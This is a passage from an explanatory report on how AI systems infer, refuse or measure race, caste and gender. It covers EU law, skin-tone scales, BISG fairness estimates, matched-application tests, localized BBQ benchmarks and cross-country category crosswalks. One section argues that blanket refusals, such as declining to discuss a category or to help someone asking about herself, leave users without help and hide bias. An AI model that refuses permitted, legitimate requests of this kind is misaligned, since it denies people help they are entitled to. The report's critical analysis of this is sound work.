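Sorting people by skin colour is another gap in the ban. A shop could have a camera label visitors "dark-skinned" and send guards to follow them, with much the same result as if it had labelled them "black". The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear how the ban will apply to systems that allow a similar outcome without an explicit inference. It is also unclear how the ban applies to crowds. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover systems that categorise a whole group without singling out individuals,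 but software that estimates the ethnic make-up of a crowd often classifies each face and then adds up the results.

The exception for datasets is important for fairness testing. The Act's explanatory note, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*, mentions sorting images by hair or eye colour. The Commission goes further in its guidelines, accepting that labelling by group may be necessary to make training data representative. In some cases, the Act's rules for high-risk systems may even require it. European law therefore treats labelling data to check a dataset differently from attaching a lasting label to an individual. The law is less clear when a person agrees to be classified. EU data protection law allows some uses of sensitive data with explicit consent, but Article 5(1)(g) has no exception for consent, and the Future of Privacy Forum says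 that regulators need to clarify how the two rules interact.

### What refusal can hide

The research that led companies to withdraw gender labels depended on recording people's gender. Buolamwini and Gebru could compare error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men only because they had recorded the gender and skin type of 1,270 faces. Scheuerman and colleagues used the gender that people had given for themselves. If nobody had been willing to record gender or skin type, the companies could have kept reporting high average accuracy.

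For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or in closely related jobs. Many lacked the demographic data they felt they needed to find bias, although most available fairness tools require that data or a proxy for it. Some had no access to any personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. US law, for example, requires most mortgage lenders to record applicants' race but generally bars lenders from asking about it for other kinds of consumer credit.

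The interviewees also shared many concerns with the critics of gender recognition, including how to define the categories, how to get meaningful consent and whether a private company should infer anyone's group at all. Andrus and colleagues do not conclude that companies should simply collect more data. The interviews show only the obstacles that practitioners report, and people who work on fairness are likely to value such data more than the people it describes do. Still, the interviews are good evidence that a company can avoid sensitive data for respectable reasons and then be unable to tell which people its product serves badly.

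A model also keeps what it has learned about a group after the group label is removed. Scheuerman and colleagues looked at the general image labels that services produced alongside their male or female classification. Microsoft's software described a woman with long hair and heavy makeup as "beautiful" and "pretty", labels that the services rarely gave to men. IBM's labels included "women's shorts" and "young lady (heroine)". An app that used such labels could treat men and women differently even if its supplier had deleted the gender field. Similarly, a lender's model that never outputs a race can still base its results on a surname or district. Refusal makes such differences in treatment harder to notice, because there is no longer a label to compare with the decision.

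Another objection is that refusals reflect what people in one place consider sensitive. In 2019, Amazon and IBM offered labels for gender but not for race. Some smaller US companies and foreign firms, such as China's Face++, did include race. An undated page from Baidu, a Chinese company, listed the possible races as "yellow, white, black, and arabs". American companies had good reasons to be nervous about race, but a developer in Chennai might have worried more about caste.

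The rules for chat models have the same weakness. Anthropic's 2024 policy lists the same characteristics as Article 5(1)(g), in the same order, so a European list that includes trade union membership but not caste became a rule for customers in India. The remedy is to add the missing characteristics, and their omission is not an argument against refusing to infer race. But a developer cannot treat a model's refusal to infer a few familiar characteristics as proof that it handles group identity carefully everywhere.

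### Individuals, categories and group data

"Refusal" can mean that a system won't label an individual, won't discuss a category, or won't let anyone collect data about groups. The arguments for refusing to label individuals are much better than those for the other two.

A model should normally decline to tell one person which group another belongs to. The person being described has not agreed to it, cannot correct a mistake and may be harmed even more by a correct answer than by a wrong one. Declining matters most when the answer would affect a job, a home or someone's safety, and when a customer sends thousands of names at once. The possibility that another company might provide the answer anyway matters less. One technologist interviewed by Hamidi and colleagues predicted that someone would always be willing to deploy gender recognition, and companies do still sell gender labels. But a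 landlord who has to look for another supplier faces more trouble than one who can ask the chatbot on his phone.

The case for refusing is weaker when people ask about themselves. Suppose Fernanda uploads her own photograph and asks whether a Brazilian quota commission would accept her as *parda*. She has consented, and a flat refusal would leave her without help before an important decision. A confident "yes" would also be a mistake, because commissions disagree about people who look like her. The model could explain that the commission judges visible features and ignores ancestry, describe the features in her picture that the commission might consider, and tell her how to appeal. Blind users have a similar claim to be told what someone looks like, as long as the model doesn't present its description as that person's identity.

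Refusing to discuss a category is hard to defend. A student who asks what "Dalit" means, or a worker who asks whether a manager's joke about a surname was a caste insult, needs a direct answer. None of the main arguments for refusal applies, because the model is not assigning anyone to a group. However, someone who learns that Paswan is usually a Scheduled Caste surname in Bihar can use this to draw a conclusion about a colleague. But people in Bihar already know it, so keeping it from everyone else would do little to protect Paswans and would make discrimination against them harder for outsiders to recognise. A model can explain the surname and still decline to guess the caste of each person on a list of job applicants.

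Group data needs a different rule because it is used to find out how a system treats people, not to decide how to treat any one of them. Where people can volunteer their own category and nobody can use the records against them, refusing to collect the data mostly spares the developer from learning that the system treats some groups worse. The argument for refusal is much stronger where a government or employer might seize the records, and a new government may not keep a promise to use them only for research. Collecting and keeping less can reduce that danger. Scheuerman and colleagues did not store usernames, and they destroyed the photographs after their analysis.

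A company can stop labelling people by group and still measure bias. When Microsoft announced in 2022 that it was ending its gender predictions, it also said it was collecting data to find and reduce differences in how well its face recognition worked for different demographic groups.

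## Can discrimination be measured without fixed categories?

A company that tests its face recognition for bias has to choose which groups to compare. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against grouping people by race. Machine learning researchers mostly took their racial categories from the US census, and these mean little in Europe, where governments seldom use them. The census categories also fit people of mixed descent poorly, and using them encourages the belief that race is a biological fact.

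Doh and colleagues want developers to stop using race as a category and instead measure the traits that lead to discrimination in a particular setting, such as skin tone, facial features, spoken language or nationality. Developers would choose the traits with specialists and the communities affected. But traits also need lists of options, so replacing race with a trait such as language can still leave some people without an option that fits. In an interview with Rogliano-Aubry in *Exploring in-betweenness in AI systems*, Doh describes a workshop exercise about a fictional multilingual person whom a government system files under "Other" because none of its language options fits.

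Alex Hanna and three colleagues at Google also see race as a social construct, but in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* they conclude that researchers should keep measuring it. People sort one another by race and institutions treat them accordingly, so a study that leaves race out can miss the resulting inequality. They object to treating race as one fixed attribute. They adapt a list of its dimensions from the sociologist Wendy Roth and argue that researchers should measure the dimension that matches the harm they are studying.

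| Dimension | How researchers record it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | an open question | voting, friendships, political movements |
| Self-classification | a box ticked on a form | population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race, from appearance | an observer's first impression | racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, after interaction | an observer's judgement, based on cues such as accent or surname | discrimination at work and in housing |
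| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | skin colour, hair, facial features | discrimination, gaps in income |

A study of police stops in Brazil that relied on self-classification would count Fernanda as black, though officers may well see her as white. People's answers can also change. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which self-identification shifted with a person's arrest record, so a study of arrests that relied on it could partly be measuring how arrests affect the way people identify.

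The two sides would often choose the same measure. Both would use skin tone to test a camera that exposes dark skin badly. They would choose different measures for a landlord who turns away anyone he believes to be black, including a light-skinned applicant whose family he knows. He is acting on the category, and a record of her skin tone would not reveal the discrimination. Matching the measure to the harm works in both cases, so it is the better general rule. It requires the developer to know roughly how the harm happens, but developers often run an audit to find that out.

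### Skin tone

For decades the usual measure of skin tone was the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types, and the two darkest were added later. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-shade alternative, which Google released for anyone to use. An annotator compares a photograph with ten colour samples and picks the closest, trying to discount the lighting.

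Annotators can judge skin tone from pictures approximately. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labeled 3,564 people and two others relabeled 1,000 of them. Pairs of annotators chose the same shade only 38.8% of the time but were within one shade of each other 88% of the time, compared with 10% and 28% for random picks. Lighting is a large part of the difficulty, since someone with the darkest of the ten shades can look like a 3 in a very bright picture.

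Annotators' location also seems to affect how they label skin tone. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to label the same portraits. The two groups differed significantly on three portraits, with those in India tending to choose shades 3 to 5 and those in the United States 5 to 7. The researchers tested each portrait separately, so one or two of these differences could be chance. But in a much larger pool of annotators, labels also varied systematically across five regions. A company that hires all its annotators in one country can therefore end up applying a local standard, even with a scale that looks universal.

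Skin tone is the right measure when colour itself affects the result. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined a dermatology model that learned from doctors' descriptions of skin disease. Among images of the same disease, the odds that an annotator had recorded redness were about a sixth as high for dark skin as for light skin. The odds that the model reported redness were about a quarter as high for dark skin as for light skin, even though it wasn't given the patients' skin types. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so part of the gap may be unavoidable. Grouping the patients by race instead would have made the gap less clear.

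Image generators can also rank differently when they are tested on skin tone rather than race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had three generators make 100 pictures of people for each of 50 occupations, 50 surnames and 50 home regions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each picture by apparent race, compared the results with US census data, and measured skin tone separately. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo diverged most from the census figures but produced the widest range of skin tones.

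Measuring skin tone cannot replace measuring race, or the reverse. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets users set racial targets for generated pictures but checks only the resulting skin tones, and it does not claim that meeting a target for one meets a target for the other. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) found that prompts naming an ethnic group produced people with nearly identical skin tones, although real groups vary widely. A race classifier could miss this problem because it could still match every picture to the named group.

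### Letting software find the groups

Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that a system that ignores race will learn existing inequality and repeat it, but that using racial labels helps to preserve the categories. They propose using software to find groups that live apart, then using those groups in fairness tests.

Each person gets a list of yes-or-no features related to appearance, class and national origin. The software adds up the features of everyone in each district, adjusts for the district's size, and finds the combination that varies most between districts. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) Each feature receives a weight, and a person's score is the sum of the weights of the features they have:

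score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

People who score above a threshold form one group and everyone else forms the other. Suppose 80% of one district's residents have dark skin and 75% have immigrant parents, compared with 20% and 25% in another, and half the residents of each are left-handed. Dark skin gets a weight of 0.77, immigrant parents 0.64 and left-handedness zero. Someone with dark skin and immigrant parents scores 1.41. With a threshold of 0.7, a dark-skinned person with native-born parents joins the group, but a light-skinned person with immigrant parents does not. A threshold of 0.6 would include both, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

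This method is attractive because its groups come from the place where the developer will use the system. It could also detect segregation between groups that are not on any official list. A second version uses social networks and adds up the features of each connected pair of people instead of those of a district's residents.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested either version, and they accept that the groups might not match what anyone recognises as race. In a city where people mainly sort themselves by income, the software might find only a rich group and a poor group. Hanna and colleagues also object that a measure designed around housing may make little sense for courts or schools, and that people will read "race-like" groups as races. Customers of genetic testing companies, for instance, read ancestry results as race despite scientists' warnings. Another practical drawback is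 that the developer would need personal data about everyone's appearance, class and origins.

### Asking people to describe themselves

An open question lets people choose their own terms, but researchers then have to make thousands of different answers comparable. Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026), in *In your own words*, asked 1,004 people in the United States to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation in at least two or three sentences each. Software converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and picked out recurring patterns. A language model then named each pattern and marked which answers contained it. This produced 26 themes for race, such as speaking Spanish or feeling out of place in one's group.

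About 67% of participants thought their description added important information about their race that the tick-boxes had missed, and 61% thought the same for gender. The odds of saying so were five times as high for people from gender minorities as for others. Some themes in the descriptions were associated with health. People who felt they did not fully belong to their racial group reported worse mental and physical health, a difference that a comparison between racial groups would hide.

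The standard categories explained little of the variation in who mentioned a theme, typically 15% for race. That figure partly reflects the question, which suggested customs and languages as things people might discuss. Two black people can differ in whether they mention food. The themes can also be unreliable, since the model's labels agreed only moderately well with human ones (a median kappa of 0.65). Open text is an improvement because it postpones the choice of categories until after people have spoken, but anyone who wants to compare loan approvals still has to group the answers.

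A better question also doesn't help if hardly anyone from a group takes part. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six collections of recorded speech that developers use to build or test voice software. Speakers listed as transgender or non-binary made up between 0% and 1.4% of each. The Edinburgh collection let people write in their own gender, but only one of its 122 speakers (0.8%) was listed as transgender or non-binary, which is too few to estimate an error rate for the group.

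None of the 94,911 speakers in Common Voice were recorded as transgender or non-binary. It offered "male", "female", "transgender" and "non-binary" as separate options, so a trans man who ticked "male" would not be counted as transgender. Others may have chosen not to take part or left the question blank. Sheppard and colleagues point out that voices are hard to anonymise and that being openly queer can be dangerous. Researchers who belonged to the community recruited more successfully through social media and word of mouth, but their two collections have only 14 and 20 speakers. For one of the collections, people must meet the lead researcher before they can get any recordings.

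### Estimates that nobody keeps

LinkedIn, by contrast, has plenty of members, but only about 6% of those in the US have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, by LinkedIn researchers Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), describes how the company tests its ranking systems without giving any member a single racial label.

The system uses BISG, the surname-and-place method described earlier, to calculate the probability that a member belongs to each of six categories. It keeps the probabilities instead of picking the likeliest category. If pᵢ is the probability that member i belongs to a group, and yᵢ is 1 when the member gets a good result and 0 otherwise, then

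estimated rate for the group = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

A fairness team holds the racial estimates and a product team holds the results. They exchange encrypted data, the fairness team adds up the weighted results without being able to read them, and the product team decrypts only the totals. The software deletes the individual estimates afterwards. Before any of this, it randomly changes some of the survey answers:

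chance of keeping an answer = e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

A lower ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. If ε were 2, the software would keep about 60% of the answers, so nobody could be sure that a particular record was true.

The encryption protects members but doesn't make the estimates of their race more accurate. Suppose half of the members have an 80% chance of being black and half have a 20% chance, and the system shows a job to 50% of black members and 80% of the rest. The formula gives rates of 59.6% and 70.4%, so it reports a gap of about 11 points when the real gap is 30. With other data, it could overstate the gap. Members' own survey answers can help correct this, but the people who volunteer them may not be typical.

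The method also keeps the American categories. It depends on the US census's surname tables, and most countries publish nothing similar. Dasanaike found that language models can now make such guesses for other countries, but encrypting a model's guesses about Lebanese sects would not make them more accurate.

### Parents' birthplaces and invented applicants

French law mostly rules out official racial categories, so researchers in France have long had to work without them. The national statistics institute and the demographic institute INED run a large survey, *Trajectoires et Origines*, that asks people where they and their parents were born and whether they have experienced discrimination. Most people can report these birthplaces without choosing an identity, and researchers can use them to compare the children of Algerian immigrants with other people who have similar qualifications.

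Parents' origin doesn't show how people look, though. A white person whose French settler parents were born in Algiers is counted as having a parent from Algeria. After enough generations, black families can no longer be identified, as with the census question on parents' birthplace. The survey's 2019–20 edition added questions about grandparents, which delays that problem by a generation.

Researchers can measure discrimination without recording anyone's origin by sending employers matched job applications from invented people who differ only in a signal such as a name, then comparing how many replies each gets. In a French experiment published in 2010, Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort gave two applicants the same Senegalese surname, Diouf. Marie had worked for a Catholic charity and Khadija for a Muslim one. Employers invited Marie to interviews about two and a half times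 as often as Khadija. Because both women appeared to be of Senegalese origin, the difference suggests that employers were reacting to religion, which a comparison by race would have missed.

The same test works well on software. A developer can give a hiring model the same CV a thousand times under different names without risking anyone's privacy. Because the researcher changes only the name, such tests also meet a common objection to treating race as a cause, which is that nobody can change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same.

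The method still relies on categories, because the researcher needs to know what "Khadija" suggests to a French employer. But they are the employer's categories, which are the ones that matter if the employer discriminates. The method shows only how someone reacts to a signal on paper. It misses unequal schooling, discrimination after hiring, and the experience of people whose names don't suggest a group.

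### Why caste is harder

Caste has no reliable visible marker. A Brahmin and a Chamar from the same village may have the same skin tone, speak the same language, and have parents born a few streets apart. None of the traits that Doh and colleagues name would distinguish the two, although their proposal leaves room for other traits, such as surnames.

Software that looks for segregation might do better. In many Indian villages, Dalit families live in a separate quarter, and most people marry within their jati, so a network of marriages would contain clear groups. But the software could separate these groups only if its data included something like surnames or family occupations. If it succeeded, it would rebuild a list of jatis and assign each villager to one, creating the record many Dalits would least want an employer to have.

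LinkedIn's method would need a table of surnames by caste, which India does not publish. Names are also much less informative about caste in Rajasthan than in Bihar. An open-ended question would let people give their jati in their own words, but those who hide their caste at work have good reason not to answer.

Matched applications are the best way to measure discrimination, at least at the hiring stage, because a surname is often the only clue an employer has to an applicant's group. Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent such applications to private employers in India for a study published in 2007. The odds of a positive response were about one-third lower for applicants with Dalit names than for equally qualified applicants with high-caste Hindu names. The tests of language models that vary only the surname are based on this design.

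A man called Kumar might pass that test but face discrimination later, when colleagues ask about his village or family and work out his caste. They would be reacting to his descent, and his name is only one clue to that. An auditor could use the measure in the table above and record what people infer after interaction, perhaps by asking him what caste his colleagues think he is. If a scholarship system wrongly rejects Scheduled Caste applicants, the auditor needs the legal category, because that is what the system checks. Caste therefore strongly supports matching the measure to the harm, because no single substitute for it works well in both cases.

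### What Article 4a allows

Some of these measures require sensitive data. EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health and political opinions. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses an earlier provision of the AI Act that let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a broader permission, Article 4a, to the Act. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

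Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the conditions:

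- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use by technical means and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents access, and no other party receives or sees the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- It records why using the data was strictly necessary.

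These conditions apply in addition to ordinary data protection law. They also require companies to consider substitutes first, so a company testing a hiring tool would have to explain why invented CVs, which are synthetic data, are not enough. It might reply that invented CVs cannot show whether the tool makes more mistakes about real applicants from one group. The ban on sharing seems to favour a design like LinkedIn's, which two teams run inside one company, over an audit in which outsiders receive the records. Deleting the data protects people, but a company that checks the same tool a year later may have to ask everyone for it again.

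DLA Piper notes that Article 4a does not create a general duty to look for bias. The Act's obligations for most stand-alone high-risk systems, which include examining datasets for bias, start only on 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that prefers not to check for bias can mostly leave the permission unused.

The article also doesn't provide data or categories. Many European governments have avoided counting people by race since the Holocaust, and the Race Equality Foundation (2026), a British charity, adds that some officials think counting race would make a false idea seem legitimate. A company in such a country can still compare approval rates among its own applicants without a census. But it has to write its own list of categories, and another company may use a different list. Without national figures, neither can easily tell whether the people who answered are typical, or whether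 some groups never apply.

Suppose a bank in Lyon asks 10,000 loan applicants about their origins and 6% reply, the same response rate as at LinkedIn. If 30 of those 600 describe themselves as North African and the bank approved 60% of them, the true approval rate for that group could be about 18 points higher or lower. With a thousand pairs of invented applications, the bank could measure the effect of North African names on its model's decisions to within about 4 points, without asking applicants about their origins.

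## Can one system use different categories in different countries?

A bank that lends in Lyon, São Paulo and Seoul could give its software a different list of categories in each city. A list made for one country or community and used only there is called a localized taxonomy. Storing several lists is easy, but it is harder to write each one well, to know which one applies to a given user, and to compare results across them.

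### Building a national list

The best-documented examples are tests of language models. US researchers published the BBQ benchmark in 2022, and Tomar and colleagues adapted it for India. Both versions use questions about two people, and the correct answer is "unknown" when the text does not give enough information. BBQ's stereotypes are American, and the researchers who created it warned against using it to judge how a model would behave in another culture.

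*KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adapted the BBQ benchmark for South Korea. Four of the researchers, all native Koreans, reviewed BBQ's templates, which are question outlines with blanks for the groups. They kept a template if Koreans hold the same stereotype about the same group, and a translator replaced American details, such as changing Walmart to the Korean chain E-Mart. They changed the target group if Koreans hold the stereotype about a different group. For example, BBQ links drug use with poverty, while Koreans link it with wealth. They dropped templates that made no sense in Korea, such as one about Americans' obsession with guns.

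The researchers kept none of the US templates on race, ethnicity or nationality unchanged. They dropped 17 and gave 33 a new target group. They merged race and ethnicity with nationality, because Koreans do not distinguish them clearly, and added four categories that BBQ lacks: region of origin, family structure, political orientation and educational background. One new template tests for the stereotype that people from Chungcheong province are slow.

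A research company then put each question to 100 Koreans, balanced by gender and age. For some stereotypes, people ticked every group to which Korean society commonly applies it. A group became a target if it received at least twice as many votes as an even spread would give it. For example, with 200 votes across ten options, an even spread is 20 each, so a target needed at least 40 votes and a comparison group could have no more than 10. For other stereotypes, people chose between two named groups, and a template stayed only if more than two-thirds of those who recognised the stereotype picked the expected group. The researchers also dropped any stereotype that more than half of respondents said did not exist. Together with a reading test, these rules cut the benchmark from 334 templates to 268.

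A model could not have replaced the survey. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose the target groups, its answer matched the survey's exactly only 23.8% of the time. Machine translation was no substitute for the adaptation either. On the templates that kept their original targets, GPT-3.5 scored 0.18 for bias on unsettled questions in the adapted version, but 0.12 when the researchers machine-translated the American text. (The score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it.)

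Two newer papers follow the same plan. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) adapts BBQ for Spain, in Spanish and Catalan. *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for Bangladesh.

| | South Korea | Spain | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| US templates kept | 107 | 145 | 76 |
| US templates changed | 42 | 68 | 64 |
| US templates dropped | 48 | 21 | 203 |
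| New templates in the final version | 119 | 110 | 372 |
| Main check on the stereotypes | 100 residents per question | an open public survey and published sources | the researchers for US templates, three students for new ones |

The counts are only roughly comparable. In Korea and Spain, "changed" means the template has different or additional target groups. In Bangladesh, it can mean only that the researchers replaced an American detail, such as the emergency number 911. Still, the teams clearly differed in how much of the American list they could use. Gomes and colleagues removed every template on race, nationality and sexual orientation. The Spanish team kept most of the race templates but changed the target groups in 23 of the 30. All three teams added stereotypes about people from particular regions of their own country, a category BBQ does not have.

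The new Bangladeshi templates seem to matter. In English, the model Qwen3-8B had a bias score of 0.29 on them and 0.11 on the adapted American ones. The two sets cover different subjects, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a developer who had only adapted the American test would have seen only the lower score.

### Which list applies to this user?

A deployed model has four main clues to which list of categories to use: the user's language, their location, what they have said about the task, and their answer if the model asks. Language is the easiest to use because it is always available, but it is unreliable.

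Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested which country models assume when a question doesn't name one. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. Annotators translated these into 12 languages and supplied the answers for 49 places, and the researchers tested 32 models. In the 11 languages other than English, the responses included the American answer 50% of the time. Coincidence would explain 26%, since some countries share the American answer.

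Some of these responses were correct. On average, 17.5% of responses gave a correct local answer and added the American one unprompted. Another 8.7% gave an answer that matched the United States when several answers were valid. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency number might say 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% replaced the local fact with an American one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

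Models also favour some countries over others that share the same language. In Spanish, their answers fit Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than expected, and Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. Training models to follow instructions reduced this imbalance but increased the number of American answers. The researchers think this is because the trained models list more possibilities and usually add the United States as an example.

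Naming the country did not entirely stop models from giving the American answer. Among models that were more than 70% accurate with the country named, the more accurate ones made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors were American answers. The questions were about facts such as tax years and phone codes, so they are only indirect evidence about race or gender, although a model that defaults to the American constitution may well default to American census categories too.

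In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) found that most models strongly favour Brazilian over European Portuguese. If that preference extends to racial categories, a model could offer someone in Lisbon the Brazilian census categories *pardo* and *preto*, although Portugal's census does not ask about race.

A model that is better at a language may not be closer to its speakers' values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying people on subjects such as work, family and religion. They compared the share of imagined people in favour of each position with the share in real surveys. Among Google's Gemma models, the ones that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values more closely. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The models' answers also changed more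 from one set of prompts to another than real survey results do between samples, which makes any match less reliable. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to test that rather than infer it from a model's fluency.

Location has a different weakness, because the country someone is in may not be the one whose rules matter. A Brazilian on exchange in Boston who is applying to a federal university in Brazil needs Brazil's list of categories. If a company's software sends the request, the location may be that of a data centre.

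What the user has said about the task is the best guide to which list of categories to use, and a company that builds on a model can name the list in its instructions. Otherwise, the user's location is a reasonable default, and language should be the last resort. If these clues conflict and the lists would give different answers, the model should ask a question such as "Which country is this form for?", which is usually enough and does not require anyone to reveal their ethnicity. When the difference is small, the model can answer and mention its assumption, for example by writing "in the Brazilian census", so that the user can correct it.

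### One set of applicants, two results

To compare results between countries, a company that uses separate lists of categories needs a crosswalk, which matches the categories on one list to those on another. Suppose a US company's software screens 2,000 job applicants in Brazil, of whom 45% are *branco*, 45% *pardo* and 10% *preto*. It approves 60% of the *brancos*, 45% of the *pardos* and 50% of the *pretos*. Head office wants to apply the American four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination, but the American form has no *pardo* category.

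| What the crosswalk does with *pardos* | Rates compared | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pools them with *pretos* | 505 of 1,100 (45.9%) against 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.77 | fails |
| counts them as white | 100 of 200 (50%) against 945 of 1,800 (52.5%) | 0.95 | passes |
| keeps them separate | *pardo* 45% and *preto* 50% against *branco* 60% | 0.75 and 0.83 | fails for *pardos* only |

The software made the same decisions in every row. The company could pass without counting all the *pardos* as white. If it counted one in five as white, and these were approved at the same rate as the rest, the ratio would rise to just over 0.80.

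The *pardo* approval rate is closer to the *preto* rate than to the *branco* one, but combining *pardos* and *pretos* for that reason would be circular. The test is meant to measure how the software treats a group, and here that treatment would define the group. If the software had approved 60% of *pardos*, the same reasoning would have classed them as white. The similar rates could also have different causes, such as schooling for one group and a prejudiced recruiter's past decisions for the other.

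The choice must depend on the purpose of the test. To check compliance with Brazil's quotas, the company should pool *pardos* with *pretos*, as the law does. To test whether recruiters react to appearance, it needs to know how recruiters see each applicant, since some people who tick *pardo* look white to strangers. For a worldwide summary, it should publish the three Brazilian rates alongside any pooled figure. It should also fix the crosswalk before seeing the results, because otherwise it has an obvious reason to prefer the second row.

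### People who bring a category with them

A system that chooses its categories by country will often fail migrants and their descendants, who may face discrimination based on categories from another country. Caste in the United States is one example. In February 2023, Seattle became the first US city to explicitly ban caste discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Seattle Ordinance Bans Caste Discrimination* (2023), the city defines caste as a rigid system of inherited status, marriage within the group, and social barriers supported by custom, law or religion. The Seattle Office for Civil Rights now investigates complaints of discrimination based on caste, along with more than twenty other protected classes.

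A plaintiff challenging the ordinance in court argued that adding "caste" to the law stigmatised Hindus. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2024. According to the case summary *ban on caste discrimination is constitutional*, the court found that the plaintiff had not shown that the ordinance burdened their religious practice.

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 403, in 2023. It would have added caste to the state's definition of ancestry and, as HR Dive reports, defined caste as a person's "perceived position" in a system of inherited status. The bill divided South Asian communities, according to CalMatters (2023), and some supporters held a month-long hunger strike. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, calling it "unnecessary" because existing categories such as ancestry already covered caste (*SB 403 Veto*, 2023). He may be right, but few court decisions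 have dealt with the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Deems Caste Bias Already Illegal, But Case Law Is Scarce* (2023).

Both texts define caste without listing any castes. A company testing its hiring software in Seattle would have to find a list elsewhere. India's official groups would be a poor match, because a manager in Seattle is more likely to react to a surname than to a legal status. California's word "perceived" suits this situation better, because a grandchild of immigrants may not know their family's jati and could still face discrimination from a colleague who thinks he knows it.

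Morgan Lewis' *Seattle Becomes First US Jurisdiction to Add Caste as a Protected Class* (2023) recommends that companies train managers to understand the caste system and recognise possible discrimination. The training can focus on behaviour, such as asking intrusive questions about family background, and leave out lists of surnames associated with particular castes.

Besides a list of categories, a system needs rules for classifying people of mixed descent, and these differ between countries. When parents in India have different castes, courts usually presume that the child has the father's, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the child can challenge this with evidence of having grown up in the mother's community. On a US form, someone with a black and a white parent can tick both boxes. In Brazil the same person might choose *pardo*, and a sibling with lighter skin might choose *branco*.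 A system that infers a child's category from the parents' will therefore make mistakes even if it has the right list.

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, object to treating countries as cultures. They accept that nationality can be useful, but recommend using it as one layer alongside local, diaspora and cross-border ties. Developers can apply this by adding categories where people need them. For example, a hiring tool in Seattle could use the US race list and a separate test for caste.

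Services that cross borders may need both lists for the same decision. Suppose a Seattle company recruits engineers in Bengaluru through a platform based in Ireland. A test using American race categories would count nearly all the applicants as "Asian" and miss any caste bias. To check for caste bias, the platform could send invented applications that differ only in surname, as in the Indian experiment described earlier. It could still report race in the American categories for the company's US staff, without having to match "Dalit" to any of them.

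### Gender terms that do not translate

Translation software usually translates the name of any gender category other than man or woman as "transgender". For several well-known terms, this translation is wrong or is right for only some of the people who use them.

- Hijras have their own households, teachers and rules of initiation. Some also call themselves transgender women, while others say that they are neither men nor women.
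- *Fa'afafine* is a Samoan word that means "in the manner of a woman". It refers to people raised as boys who take on feminine roles or ways of behaving, and many of them do not think of themselves as transgender.
- Two-spirit is an English term that Indigenous people in North America adopted at a gathering near Winnipeg in 1990. It covers roles from many different nations and can refer to gender, sexuality or a spiritual position. A two-spirit person may be a gay man who has no wish to be seen as anything but a man.

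All three terms depend partly on belonging to a particular community, so a mapping between categories may work in only one direction. Classifying a hijra as transgender may be acceptable when counting people eligible for a health programme, but converting "transgender" back to "hijra" would mislabel a transgender man in Dhaka who has never had a connection with the hijra community. Governments also classify hijras differently. Indian law includes them in its definition of a transgender person, while Bangladesh has recognised hijra as a separate gender since 2013.

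Gomes and colleagues dropped BBQ's transgender templates because the American distinction between transgender and cisgender people does not fully fit hijras. This was better than replacing "transgender" with "hijra" and keeping the American stereotypes. But they did not write new templates about hijras, so a model could repeat every common insult about hijras and still score well.

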